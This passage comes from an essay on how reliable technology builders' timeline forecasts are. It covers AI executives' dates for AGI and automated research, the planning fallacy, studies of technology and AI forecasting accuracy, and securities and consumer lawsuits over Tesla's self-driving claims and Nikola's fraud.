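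There are reasons to prefer some rows to others. A ratio of 1 has one very close precedent. When OpenAI announced the 2028 goal, it also aimed to have an "automated research intern" by September 2026. It met that earlier goal on time, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The company and the type of work are the same, but this is a single case, and the wait was only eleven months. The intern carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, while the researcher would be able to set its own research questions, according to Fortune (2026).

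The robotaxi comparison is weaker because Musk's milestone, a million cars on public roads, required wide use as well as a working system. OpenAI is aiming for a capability inside its own offices, which requires no city permits or fleet. Using Tesla's first unsupervised taxi rides for the comparison instead gives a ratio of 4.0, which would put the automated researcher in mid-2035.

The wording of the AI milestone can matter as much as the class of cases. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in June 2026 that by March 2028 OpenAI "may have a significant fraction" of its research done by AI systems working with its staff. That is a much easier milestone than a true automated researcher. By mid-August, OpenAI was using 3.1 working days of AI agents' time for every working day of its researchers' time, so one could argue that it had nearly met the easier milestone.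 But people still set the research priorities, and they had to step in at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours. On the looser wording, the ratio of actual to predicted time may be below 1, even if the stricter milestone takes until the 2030s.

### What a fair sample would need

To get a reliable ratio, a researcher would have to choose the forecasts before knowing how they turned out. One way is to pick a past date, say 1 January 2016, and search company announcements and newspapers from that time for every builder in a field, including those that later closed. Starting from today's companies or from lists of famous mistakes would bias the sample again.

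Each builder would contribute one forecast per milestone, or several that together count as one. The researcher would define arrival before looking at the results, and keep any conditions the builder attached to the forecast, such as funding. The sample should also include people who said that something would not happen by a certain year. Unresolved forecasts would stay in the sample with their minimum ratios, and abandoned projects would have their own category.

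Katja Grace and her colleagues did something similar for AI in 2016 by asking 352 experts when machines would reach a fixed list of milestones. Because the researchers chose the questions in advance, nobody could later select only the forecasts that turned out wrong. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the forecasts with events several years later and found six that were too early and six that were too late. The experts had been 90% sure that AI would beat people at the video game Angry Birds by then, and it had not. But they had also expected AI to be writing high-school history essays by about 2023, which few other people expected.

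The twelve milestones split evenly between early and late, so they don't support multiplying every AI date by two or three, although twelve is a small sample and the errors on each side could be large. The experts were also forecasting what their whole field would achieve. A company head who promises a product to investors has different information and motives, so judging such promises fairly would require a separate sample. If someone started collecting that sample now, using dates AI executives have already given, many of the promises could be checked between 2027 and 2030.

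## Does the planning fallacy cover whole fields?

The experts Grace and her colleagues surveyed in 2016 were forecasting a whole field, and their dates were too early about as often as too late. People who forecast when they will finish their own work usually give dates that are too early. An AI executive's date for AGI combines both kinds of forecast, because the executive has a plan for one company and can only guess about the rest of the field.

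### Thirty-seven theses

When Kahneman and Tversky described the planning fallacy in their 1977 report, published as an article in 1979, they had little evidence for it beyond common experience and the study of power station repairs. The main experiments came in the 1990s. For *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross telephoned 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo in Canada who were close to finishing their theses. They asked each student for a best guess of when they would hand it in, and for the dates they would expect if everything went as well as possible and as badly as possible.

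| | Average days from the call | Students who finished in time |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 | 11% |
| Best guess | 33.9 | 30% |
| Everything goes badly | 48.6 | 49% |
| Actual result | 55.5 | |

The slippage ratio for the best guesses was 1.64, by coincidence almost the same as the average for nuclear power stations. The true ratio was higher, because the averages leave out four students who still had not finished two semesters later. About half the students missed even the date they had predicted assuming a run of bad luck.

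But their guesses were still useful. The correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.77, so students who expected to take longer generally did. A supervisor could have used the predicted dates to work out roughly which theses would come first, and added about three weeks to each to estimate when it would arrive.

In later experiments, Buehler and colleagues had students say what they were thinking as they made predictions. The students mostly described how they would do the work. They seldom mentioned earlier assignments, and when they did, they usually picked ones that justified their optimism. Asked why they had been late before, they tended to blame outside events that were unlikely to happen again. They gave less forgiving explanations for an acquaintance's lateness. However, the students chose which episodes to explain, so some of their excuses may have been valid.

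The optimism disappeared when students had to work out how their past experience applied to the new assignment. On average they predicted later finish dates, but their predictions were no more accurate, because those for students who would have finished early were now off by more.

People also lose this optimism when the work is someone else's. Another 123 students each read about one person who had a computer assignment to finish and saw that person's own prediction. The people doing the assignment had expected to take 5.5 days on average, the observers expected them to take 8.5, and they took 6.8. The observers mentioned possible obstacles about four times as often. The observers' typical error was 2.7 days, against 1.8 for the people doing the work, but that difference could be due to chance. So an outsider who distrusts a builder's date may predict one that is too late.

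### Remembering the past as shorter

Buehler and colleagues thought people neglect their past experience. Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie (2005), in *Underestimating the Duration of Future Events*, proposed instead that people consult it but remember past tasks as shorter than they were. If so, people shouldn't underestimate how long a task will take if they have never done it.

Experiments with origami fit this prediction. Students about to fold three paper rabbits for the first time expected to need 20 minutes but took 11. Others, who gave an estimate only after folding theirs, thought they had taken 10 minutes but had taken 13.5. With practice, students also began to underestimate how long future rabbits would take.

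If bad memory is the problem, accurate records should help. Roy, Mitten and Christenfeld (2008), in *Correcting Memory Improves Accuracy of Predicted Task Duration*, gave people the measured times from their own or other people's attempts, and predictions improved in all three experiments. Kahneman would also expect this, since other people's measured times are an outside view. Both explanations can be true, and Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie themselves argued in a reply to critics that memory bias coexists with the planning fallacy.

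A third explanation is that optimism is pleasant. *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy* proposes that people expect a task to be easy because they enjoy looking forward to an easy task, and that this enjoyment outweighs the harm from planning badly. The model predicts that paying people for accurate forecasts will reduce the bias and paying them for speed will worsen it, and the experiments it draws on generally fit these predictions. An AI executive in a race is closer to the people paid for speed, even if he believes every date he gives.

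Task length also matters. *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration* (Roy and Christenfeld, 2008) looked at tasks lasting up to 15 minutes. People tended to overestimate the duration of tasks that took less than two minutes and underestimate that of longer ones.

A large project can overrun even when people overestimate many of its small tasks. In one software project with 443 recorded tasks, 215 took less time than predicted and 196 took more, but the whole project took 3,130 hours of work instead of the predicted 2,723. This can happen because a task predicted to take 30 hours can come in at most 30 hours under the estimate but can run hundreds of hours over.

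### From one laboratory to a field

The bias is therefore best established for people who are doing the work themselves, have a plan in mind, and can explain away earlier delays. OpenAI, which aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, meets at least the first two conditions. Hassabis's forecast of AGI within two to three years is harder to classify, because another company could build it first and nobody has a complete plan for doing so.

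The bias plausibly carries over anyway. Only a few companies train the largest models, so when the head of one describes his own plans, he is also describing a good part of the field. Whatever delays his company, such as a chip shortage or a training method that stops improving, will probably delay its rivals too. Kahneman and Tversky add that experts often assume, without saying so, that conditions will stay normal. A war that interrupted the supply of chips would delay AGI, and few disruptions seem likely to bring it forward.

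On the other hand, a field needs only one success. Suppose five Waterloo students all expect to finish by the same day, and each has a 30% chance of doing so, the same as the real students had of meeting their best guess. As with the vaccine candidates, the chance that at least one succeeds depends on whether they all face the same obstacle. If their delays are unrelated, that chance is 83%, so someone will probably finish on time even though each student will probably be late.

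How far the bias applies to AGI therefore depends on whether AI companies get stuck on the same problems. They use similar methods and buy similar chips, which suggests they often will. But they also hire one another's staff and copy what works, so one company's solution soon helps the rest.

A distant milestone also gives a forecaster less of a plan to be optimistic about. An executive may know in detail how the company will train its next model, but AGI may depend on discoveries that nobody has made. As with the leukaemia cure, Kahneman and Tversky's account doesn't imply that guesses about AGI's date must be too early. The origami result doesn't settle whether those guesses are too early or too late either, because the students had instructions and a finished rabbit in front of them, and AI researchers have no equivalent.

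### How forecasts of technology turned out

Several researchers have checked old forecasts of whole technologies. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Richard Albright examined 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed in 1967 as very likely by the end of the twentieth century. Albright's judges rated about 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications as correct, but fewer than half of those in every other area. He attributed the difference to long, steady falls in the cost of computing, which gave forecasters a trend to follow.

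A list like this can reveal predictions that were too early much more easily than ones that were too late, because Kahn and Wiener were wrong if an innovation had not arrived by 2000 but still got credit if it arrived in 1970.

Shannon Fye, Carie Mullins and two colleagues found in *An Examination of Factors Affecting Accuracy in Technology Forecasts* (2013) that forecasters overestimated how long a technology would take about as often as they underestimated it. By contrast, 70% of the thesis students were late. Near-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones, and forecasts based on numerical trends were more accurate than those based on judgment. Experts were good at predicting whether something would happen, but trends were better for predicting when.

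The even split may understate how many forecasts were much too early, because nobody knows the full delay of a technology that still hasn't arrived. Even so, it is the best evidence that people forecasting a whole field don't lean towards early dates as strongly as people forecasting their own work.

Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti checked forecasts from the 1990s about the technology armies would have by 2020, and in 2018 rated their overall accuracy as quite high. Forecasts about gathering and processing information were clearly more accurate than forecasts about physical effects, such as new weapons or armour. Albright and Fye's team had also found that forecasts about computers were unusually accurate. AGI is a computing milestone, so these findings give some reason to trust its forecast dates more than those for fusion. But most of the successful forecasts extended an existing trend,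 and it isn't clear which trend, if any, reaches AGI at a known point.

### Karnofsky and Luu

Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of the foundation Open Philanthropy, had argued in a series of essays that AI might transform the world this century. One objection was that people who make such long-range forecasts have always been wrong. He answered it in June 2022 in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, using a review he had commissioned from the research firm Arb, which scored old predictions by three science fiction writers. Of the unambiguous predictions, Isaac Asimov got 23 of 52 right (44%), Arthur C. Clarke 129 of 277 (47%) and Robert Heinlein 19 of 60 (32%).

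Karnofsky thought Asimov's record was impressive and Heinlein's poor. He claimed only that the record gave no reason to dismiss all long-range forecasts, not that they were reliable.

Dan Luu, a software engineer, disagreed that September in *Futurist Prediction Methods and Accuracy*. He scored a different set of well-known futurists, including Ray Kurzweil and the physicist Michio Kaku, and found that most of those he could score were right no more than about 10% of the time. He also thought the grading behind Karnofsky's figures was too generous. The futurists on his list who did well knew their subject in depth or made specific bets.

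Much of the gap between 45% and 10% comes from whom each man counted and how strictly he graded. Luu's standard is better for a reader who wants to act on a prediction, because a vague forecast that a lenient judge would accept is little help in choosing a date. But predicting that a new kind of machine will exist in 50 years is difficult, and getting even a third of such predictions right could show foresight, depending on how many a well-informed person would have got right by guessing. Neither man could measure that well.

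Neither tally is much evidence for or against the planning fallacy. A prediction marked wrong might have come true two years late or might never come true, and the futurists were seldom forecasting their own work.

### Forecasters who expected too little of AI

More recent forecasts of AI have mostly erred in the opposite direction from Simon's and Minsky's. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how well people predict, held a tournament for 169 people. Some were experts on AI or other subjects. Others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, which Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews. These are the probabilities that the two groups had given to what AI went on to do:

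| What happened | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The Olympiad is a contest for the world's best school mathematicians, and AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025. If a forecaster gives each of many unrelated events a 2.3% chance, about one in 43 should happen. But these four are closely related, because better language models helped with all of them, so they are closer to one large surprise than four.

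Forecasters in the same tournament were much too hopeful about climate technology, so they did not have a general habit of expecting too little. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, but the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and the experts 600,000.

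The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a formula that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the many questions about things that change slowly.

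A group that expected AGI soon did fairly well over a single year. Around the end of 2024, 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals, forecast what would happen in 2025. Half of them thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with the results:

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
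|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research problems (1 = human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
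| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters were too high on one benchmark, too low on two, and almost exactly right on the others. Their biggest miss was revenue. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but Epoch AI calculates that even with the correct $6.4 billion, a forecaster who expected revenue to triple would have predicted only $19.2 billion.

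The results don't show that their dates for AGI are right. Those who expected AGI by 2030 were no more accurate about 2025 than those who expected it later. Two people can expect the same test scores next year but disagree by decades about how long it will take to get from those scores to AGI.

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts and superforecasters. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May 2026, some months before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The panel forecast the length of software task that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time, with length measured by how long a human expert takes. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, and the superforecasters' was 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the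 evaluation group METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

The panel's dates for AGI are far later than any executive's. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that beats nine in ten professionals on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median forecast date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

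The experts' answers imply even odds of AGI by roughly 2057, although combining medians in this way is only approximate. People may quote the experts' median of 2050 instead, which leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Including it lowers the chance of AGI by 2050 to half of 80%, or 40%. For even odds overall, the conditional chance has to be 62.5%, which falls about halfway between the median and the experts' 75% date of 2065.

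The experts' recent errors are a reason to bring that date forward, but they don't show by how much. Hassabis's date, about three decades earlier, could still be too early.

### A range one year wide

The planning fallacy is a reason to expect OpenAI's automated researcher later than March 2028, because the company is forecasting its own work. It is a weaker reason to expect AGI as a whole to arrive later than predicted, and outsiders' recent forecasts of AI progress point the other way.

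Overconfidence is another bias that applies to both. Kahneman and Tversky describe experiments in which people gave a range that they were 98% sure contained the right answer. The answer should have fallen outside the range 2% of the time, but usually it did more than 25% of the time. People did worse on questions they knew less about. Weather forecasters were an exception because, unlike people who forecast AGI, they made similar predictions every day and soon saw the results.

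Kahneman and Tversky also give a formula for how much a forecaster's knowledge of a case should narrow the range. If *ρ* is the correlation between such forecasts and what happens, and the usual statistical assumptions hold, the range for one case should be this fraction of the range for similar cases:

√(1 − *ρ*²)

The thesis students' correlation of 0.77 shrinks the range to 64% of its original width, while a correlation of 0.4 shrinks it only to 92%.

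There are no similar cases for AGI, but the panel's range can stand in for them. The experts' middle 50% ran from 2039 to 2065, a span of 26 years. An executive whose forecasts were as informative as the students' could narrow that to about 17 years, and might also have good reason to shift the whole range earlier. Hassabis's "two to three years" spans one year. If he meant it as his middle 50%, the formula would require a correlation above 0.999.

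## Incentives, courts and markets

A builder who gives a range as narrow as Hassabis's may be too sure of himself. He may also have picked the dates for their effect on investors, customers or recruits. The difference matters because an overconfident forecaster may improve once he sees how similar projects turned out, while someone who knows his date is wrong will change it only if he loses something by being wrong.

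### Cooked forecasts and sincere ones

Strategic misrepresentation means giving a forecast one doesn't believe in order to win money or approval. In 2003 Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued in the *Harvard Business Review* that executives' rosy forecasts come mainly from optimism. Flyvbjerg (2003), in *Delusions of Success*, replied that they had underrated the deliberate "cooking" of forecasts to get ventures started, and that the penalties for it were minor. He thought this was as true of public works as of dot-com companies going public.

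Flyvbjerg's argument rests partly on forecasters' experience. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) says optimism would be a credible explanation if beginners were producing the estimates, but experienced forecasters have seen many overruns and should have learned from them. Kahneman and Lovallo doubted that even experts learn so reliably, and the students who explained away their own late assignments are evidence for their view.

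Some people admit to deliberately skewing forecasts. In *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*, Flyvbjerg (2021) quotes a consultant who asked an engineer why his cost estimates were always too low. The engineer answered that "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built". Such admissions show that strategic misrepresentation happens, but not how often, and most concern costs rather than dates.

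Kahneman later interviewed officials who plan infrastructure around New York, and he and Flyvbjerg agreed that optimism and misrepresentation both play a part. Flyvbjerg expects optimism to be the main cause in small projects and misrepresentation in big ones, where people compete for large sums. AI companies raise enormous sums, so by his reasoning they face strong pressure to misrepresent.

But a planner of public works needs to mislead a government only once, because a government that has dug half a tunnel will usually pay to finish it. An AI company has to keep raising money from investors who heard its earlier dates.

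There is also good evidence of sincere overconfidence. In 1988 Arnold Cooper, Carolyn Woo and William Dunkelberg published a survey of 2,994 Americans who had recently become business owners. Of these owners, 81% put their own chance of success at seven in ten or better, and a third put it at ten in ten. Only 39% thought businesses like theirs had at least a seven in ten chance. The owners had little to gain by misleading a researcher.

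The economists Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate measured chief executives' overconfidence by how they handled their own stock options. Most executives have too much of their wealth tied up in their company, so they should usually cash in valuable options early. Malmendier and Tate classed those who held on too long as overconfident, and in a 2008 paper they found that these executives had 65% higher odds of buying another company. An executive who keeps his own wealth at risk probably believes what he tells investors, although neither this paper nor the survey of owners examined predicted arrival dates.

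Musk has described himself as a sincere optimist. At Tesla's 2018 shareholder meeting, an investor asked whether to keep discounting dates given in "Elon time". Wieczner (2018), in *Elon Musk Admits Mistakes Caused Tesla’s Model 3 Production Delays*, reports that Musk admitted to "an issue with time" and said he was trying to recalibrate. He added, "I kind of say when I think it can occur." Ten months later, he promised a million robotaxis for 2020. If he meant the 2018 remark literally, his dates are the earliest possible ones, and listeners should expect him to miss most of them.

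### Early dates without liars

An early date can help a company raise money, sell products and hire people. flyingpenguin's *Technopuff of Broken Promises*, a blog post openly hostile to Musk, points out that Tesla announced a $2.3 billion sale of shares and convertible notes ten days after the robotaxi promise. The timing suggests a motive, but a company that sincerely expected a million robotaxis would also want to tell investors before asking for money.

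Incentives can bias the dates people hear toward early ones even if nobody lies. Investors may back only the founder who sincerely predicts the earliest date, so funding can select for optimists, just as career choices do.

Other incentives push dates later. When a listed company misses its own profit forecast, its shares usually fall, so managers often prefer a forecast they can beat. Lawyers add warnings because investors may sue. A company that wants to avoid a regulator's attention may describe its technology more modestly than it does on stage.

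### Public dates and private ones

If incentives affect the dates builders predict, we would expect a builder to give different dates to different audiences. Four comparisons can test this, and their results don't all agree.

*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects early OpenAI emails that became public through Musk's lawsuit against the company and OpenAI's replies to it. In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote to Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost definitely impossible. In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research head, told Musk that within three years robotics should be solved and there should be convincing chatbots. He also thought enough computing power for a real chance of AGI could exist in as little as four years, with the right algorithm following two to four years later.

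When OpenAI launched in December 2015, it said only that it was hard to predict when human-level AI would arrive. So its leaders were bolder in private than in public, the opposite of what one would expect from strategic misrepresentation. Their private forecasts were also too early. If ChatGPT was the first convincing chatbot, Sutskever's three-year forecast took 5.4 years to come true, a slippage ratio of 1.8.

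But people aren't necessarily candid in private emails. Musk was OpenAI's main donor, and OpenAI (2024) says it realised early in 2017 that building AGI would take billions of dollars, so Sutskever was writing to a man whose money he needed. Musk's own private forecasts were no better. In December 2018, after leaving OpenAI's board, he told its leaders that without dramatic changes they had a 0% chance of being relevant compared with Google.

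Tesla gave California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) a more cautious account of its technology than Musk did. In July 2020 Musk said the basic functions of Level 5 autonomy would be complete that year. According to flyingpenguin, Tesla's lawyers wrote to the DMV in November and December that Full Self-Driving (FSD) "will continue to be an SAE Level 2, advanced driver-assistance feature". According to a DMV memo of a call in March 2021, Tesla's director of Autopilot software said that "Elon's tweet does not match engineering reality".

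That is a large gap, but Tesla had a reason to sound modest to the DMV, because calling the software autonomous would have required it to get permits and hand over test data. The memo also shows what an engineer believed, not what Musk believed. Tesla told the same officials that Musk was "extrapolating on the rates of improvement", which is how a sincere inside view goes wrong.

The third comparison is with Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public. A company can be liable for an important false statement in such a document even if nobody meant to deceive, so its lawyers have good reason to remove exaggerations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, finds that the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. By his account, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose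 to its rivals if it fails to do this.

Anthropic makes a similar case to the public in *When AI builds itself*, which says that AI that builds its own successors could do enormous good but could also make it harder for people to keep control. The filing therefore suggests that Anthropic's leaders believe the main part of what they say in public. According to Mowshowitz, the company has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power, more than five times what it has raised.

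Even so, a prospectus is meant to sell shares, and a plan to automate research may appeal to buyers. Scientific American reports that Anthropic called for a pause in AI development days after confidentially filing to go public, and that sceptics saw its startling statements as business strategy. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down the danger. But Nolan was struck that it mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" at all (*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). The filing is better evidence about Anthropic's direction than about Amodei's dates, since Mowshowitz's ten main takeaways include no year for closing the loop.

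People who have left a company have less reason to promote it. Daniel Kokotajlo, the critic of the term "outside view", resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. He expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth as a result, though OpenAI later withdrew its threat to take them. His predicted dates for AGI were about as early as the executives'. Salesmanship is a poor explanation for his dates, but he had chosen to work at OpenAI, so he may share the optimism of people who join the field.

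Of the four comparisons, only Tesla's clearly shows a builder making bolder claims to the public than his company made to others. The evidence about AI companies fits better with their leaders believing their own dates, but those dates could still be years too early.

### Late forecasts and false facts

American law treats a missed forecast differently from a false statement about the present. Suppose the head of a truck company says, "Our truck will drive itself next year," and it doesn't. He was wrong, but he may have believed what he said. If he says, "Our truck drove itself here this morning," when it came on a trailer, the statement was false when he made it.

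The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives forecasts a "safe harbour". Investors can't win damages over a forward-looking statement if the company identified it as one and added meaningful warnings, or if the investors can't prove that the speaker knew it was false. This is why Tesla opens its results calls with a warning that results may differ from its forecasts. The safe harbour doesn't cover a company's first sale of shares to the public, so Anthropic can't rely on it for its prospectus.

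Courts also ignore puffery, which is praise too vague for a sensible investor to rely on, such as "our engineers are the best in the world". Under a 2015 Supreme Court ruling, a sincere opinion isn't false just because it turns out wrong, though a speaker can still be liable if leaving out facts makes the opinion misleading.

Tesla has faced several kinds of case over its self-driving claims:

| Who complained | About what | Position in late 2026 |
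|---|---|---|
| Investors, in California | Safety, abilities and dates, 2019 to 2023 | Tesla won, and won again on appeal in December 2025 |
| Investors, in a later suit | Success in developing the technology | Tesla asked for dismissal in April 2026 |
| Buyers, in California | The claim that cars had the hardware for full self-driving | Pending, but buyers can't currently sue as a class |
| 88 owners, in South Korea | Refunds for FSD | The owners lost in October 2026 |
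| California's DMV | The names Autopilot and Full Self-Driving | The DMV won in December 2025, and Tesla stopped using Autopilot |

### The investors' case

A federal judge in San Francisco dismissed the investors' suit in September 2024. She found that some of the statements were not necessarily false, and she treated many of Musk's claims as puffery and others as forward-looking (Insurance Journal, 2024). The investors appealed.

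In *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025), the Ninth Circuit ruled against investors who had challenged eight statements about timing, at least four of which were clearly opinions. The judges held that the investors had not adequately alleged that Musk disbelieved his own dates. Tesla's letters to the DMV didn't help the investors, because they came after the challenged statements and concerned only one feature, driving on city streets. Tesla had also never told the DMV that Musk's timeline was impossible.

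The investors also had to show that Musk intended to deceive or was extremely reckless. They pointed out that he had sold a large share of his available stock, but the judges replied that he sold it after the bad news had come out and needed cash to buy Twitter. The judges also found former employees' accounts too vague about what he knew. Tesla's repeated warnings that the technology might take longer than planned counted in its favour.

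A Ninth Circuit panel refused to rehear a case alleging that Tesla made misleading claims about its self-driving technology (Mealey's, *9th Circuit Won't Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology*, 2026). When Tesla sought to dismiss a later investor suit over its self-driving goals, it argued that it had already beaten "nearly identical allegations" (Ruscoe, *Tesla Wants Out Of Investor Suit Over Its Self-Driving Goals*, 2026).

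The case ended before a trial without any court finding Musk's dates reasonable, and the judges never decided whether the safe harbour applied. Investors in such cases usually can't demand a company's internal documents until a judge lets the suit go ahead. To get that far, they need evidence of what an executive privately believed, but most of that evidence is in the documents.

### Buyers and regulators

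The Californian buyers' case depends less on dates. The buyers object to a statement on Tesla's website that cars sold from October 2016 onwards had the hardware needed for full self-driving. Musk's 2025 admission that Tesla would have to replace older computers seems to contradict it. The statement was partly a claim about the car and partly a forecast, because nobody could be sure what hardware was needed before the software existed.

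Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports that on 16 October the Ninth Circuit overturned an order letting thousands of Tesla buyers sue together, because they couldn't show that every buyer had seen Tesla's statement about self-driving. The court didn't decide whether the statement was false. Investors often don't have to show that each of them saw a company's public statements, because courts will presume that the share price reflects those statements.

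A buyer suing alone over a few thousand dollars may spend more on lawyers than he could win. A ruling that buyers can't sue as a class can therefore protect a company almost as well as a win on the merits.

Thirteen days later a court in Seoul rejected the 88 owners' claim. The court found that the FSD package had never promised a car that drove itself without human involvement, and that Tesla had already delivered some of the features (Colliander 2026, *Domstol*). Owners who paid because of what Musk said on stage had bought a product whose description promised much less.

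The DMV had more success. It brought its case in 2022 over the product names and didn't have to show what Musk believed or which advertisement each buyer had read. According to flyingpenguin, the DMV ruled on 16 December 2025 that the name Autopilot was misleading and broke state law. It gave Tesla 60 days to drop the name or lose its state sales licence for 30 days. Tesla had dropped it by 17 February 2026. The ruling gave buyers no money and didn't stop Musk from predicting dates.

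Precise language can make a builder easier to sue. In March 2025 a federal court in Michigan ruled on investors' claims that General Motors and Cruise had overstated how ready their driverless cars were. Cooley (2026), a law firm, says the judge distinguished sharply between plain English and technical terms, and warns that jargon can count against a company. A term like "Level 4" has a published definition, so a court can check whether a car met it. This gives companies a reason to prefer vague milestones.

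### Trevor Milton's truck

Trevor Milton founded Nikola, a company that planned to build electric and hydrogen trucks. In 2016 he presented a truck on stage as fully functioning, though it couldn't drive under its own power. Nikola later published a video that appeared to show it driving along a road, but the company had towed it up a hill and let it roll down. Milton also claimed that Nikola was making cheap hydrogen when it wasn't making any.

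In October 2022 a jury convicted Nikola's founder, Trevor Milton, of fraud, and a judge later sentenced him to four years in prison. Prosecutors could prove the case because Milton had said things already existed when they didn't, and Nikola's staff knew they didn't. Nikola's optimistic production dates alone would probably not have been enough for a conviction. President Trump pardoned Milton in March 2025, a month after Nikola filed for bankruptcy.

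In October 2016 Tesla published a video that resembles Milton's more closely than any of Musk's predicted dates do. It showed a car driving itself, with a caption saying that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. According to flyingpenguin, Tesla's director of Autopilot software later testified that the company had staged the video on a route mapped in advance to show abilities the system lacked. The investors' suit covered statements from 2019 onwards, so it didn't test whether the video was fraudulent.

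These cases show that courts do little to punish missed dates. A builder who avoids false claims about the present, adds warnings and never writes down his doubts can miss dates for ten years without losing a lawsuit brought by investors. So the fact that an executive hasn't lost in court is almost no evidence that his dates are reliable.

### What lateness does to a share price

Investors can punish a late company by selling its shares, without having to prove anything. Kevin Hendricks and Vinod Singhal studied 101 announcements of new-product delays and reported in 1997 that the companies lost an average of 5.25% of their market value. Their sample covers only announced delays, and most of the products were more ordinary than a driverless car.

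A share price falls on news only when the news is worse than investors expected. If investors already assume a builder will take four times as long as it says, another missed date may not move the price. A study of price changes can therefore miss how much a long record of lateness has already lowered the price.

An example shows how large that discount could be. Suppose a robotaxi business will be worth $1 trillion when it arrives, and investors want a return of 10% a year. The business is worth $826 billion today if it arrives in two years ($1 trillion ÷ 1.1²), and $467 billion if it arrives in eight. A slippage ratio of 4 therefore removes 44% of the value, even if arrival is certain.

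Yet Tesla was still worth over a trillion dollars in October 2026, according to *Tesla Just Won in Court* (Ehsan, 2026). Investors may care more about whether the business arrives than when. In the same example, a 20% chance of arrival in two years is worth $165 billion today, but a 50% chance of arrival in six years is worth $282 billion. A company can therefore miss a date and become more valuable if what it learned in the meantime made success more likely.

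Nobody seems to have measured how much a record of missed dates lowers a technology builder's value. The nearest evidence is on takeovers. Malmendier and Tate found that a company's shares fell by an average of 0.9% when an overconfident chief executive announced a takeover, compared with 0.12% for other chief executives. Investors apparently recognise overconfidence to some extent. But Tesla's share price also depends on car sales, batteries and Musk's reputation, so nobody can infer from it when investors expect robotaxis.

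### Contracts, pay and bets

A supply contract can discipline a builder more directly than a lawsuit, because the customer only has to show that the product didn't arrive, not what the builder believed. Helion's contract with Microsoft includes penalties, but outsiders can't tell how large they are.

A penalty for missing a date discourages unrealistic promises only if it is large enough. Suppose an early date helps a start-up raise money on terms that are $50 million better, and the contract imposes a $20 million penalty for missing it. Even if the start-up is 90% sure to miss the date, the expected penalty is only $18 million, so it still gains $32 million on average by signing. The contract then makes the date look firm even though the start-up doesn't believe it. With a $100 million penalty, the expected penalty would be $90 million, and the start-up would lose $40 million on average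 by signing.

Pay can also depend on delivery. In November 2025 Tesla's shareholders approved an enormous pay plan for Musk with a ten-year limit. One of its targets is a million robotaxis in commercial operation, a number he had promised for 2020. The board didn't set the limit as a forecast and may have wanted to leave him plenty of time. The plan rewards him for running the cars rather than announcing them, but it gives him little reason to stop giving early dates, because a higher share price also counts towards his reward.

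To make a public bet, a forecaster has to name the milestone, the deadline and the odds. In 2022, after Musk said he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2029, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus offered to bet him $100,000 that it would not. Musk didn't take the bet, but that is weak evidence about his confidence, since the sum was trivial to him and he may have had no interest in arguing with Marcus.

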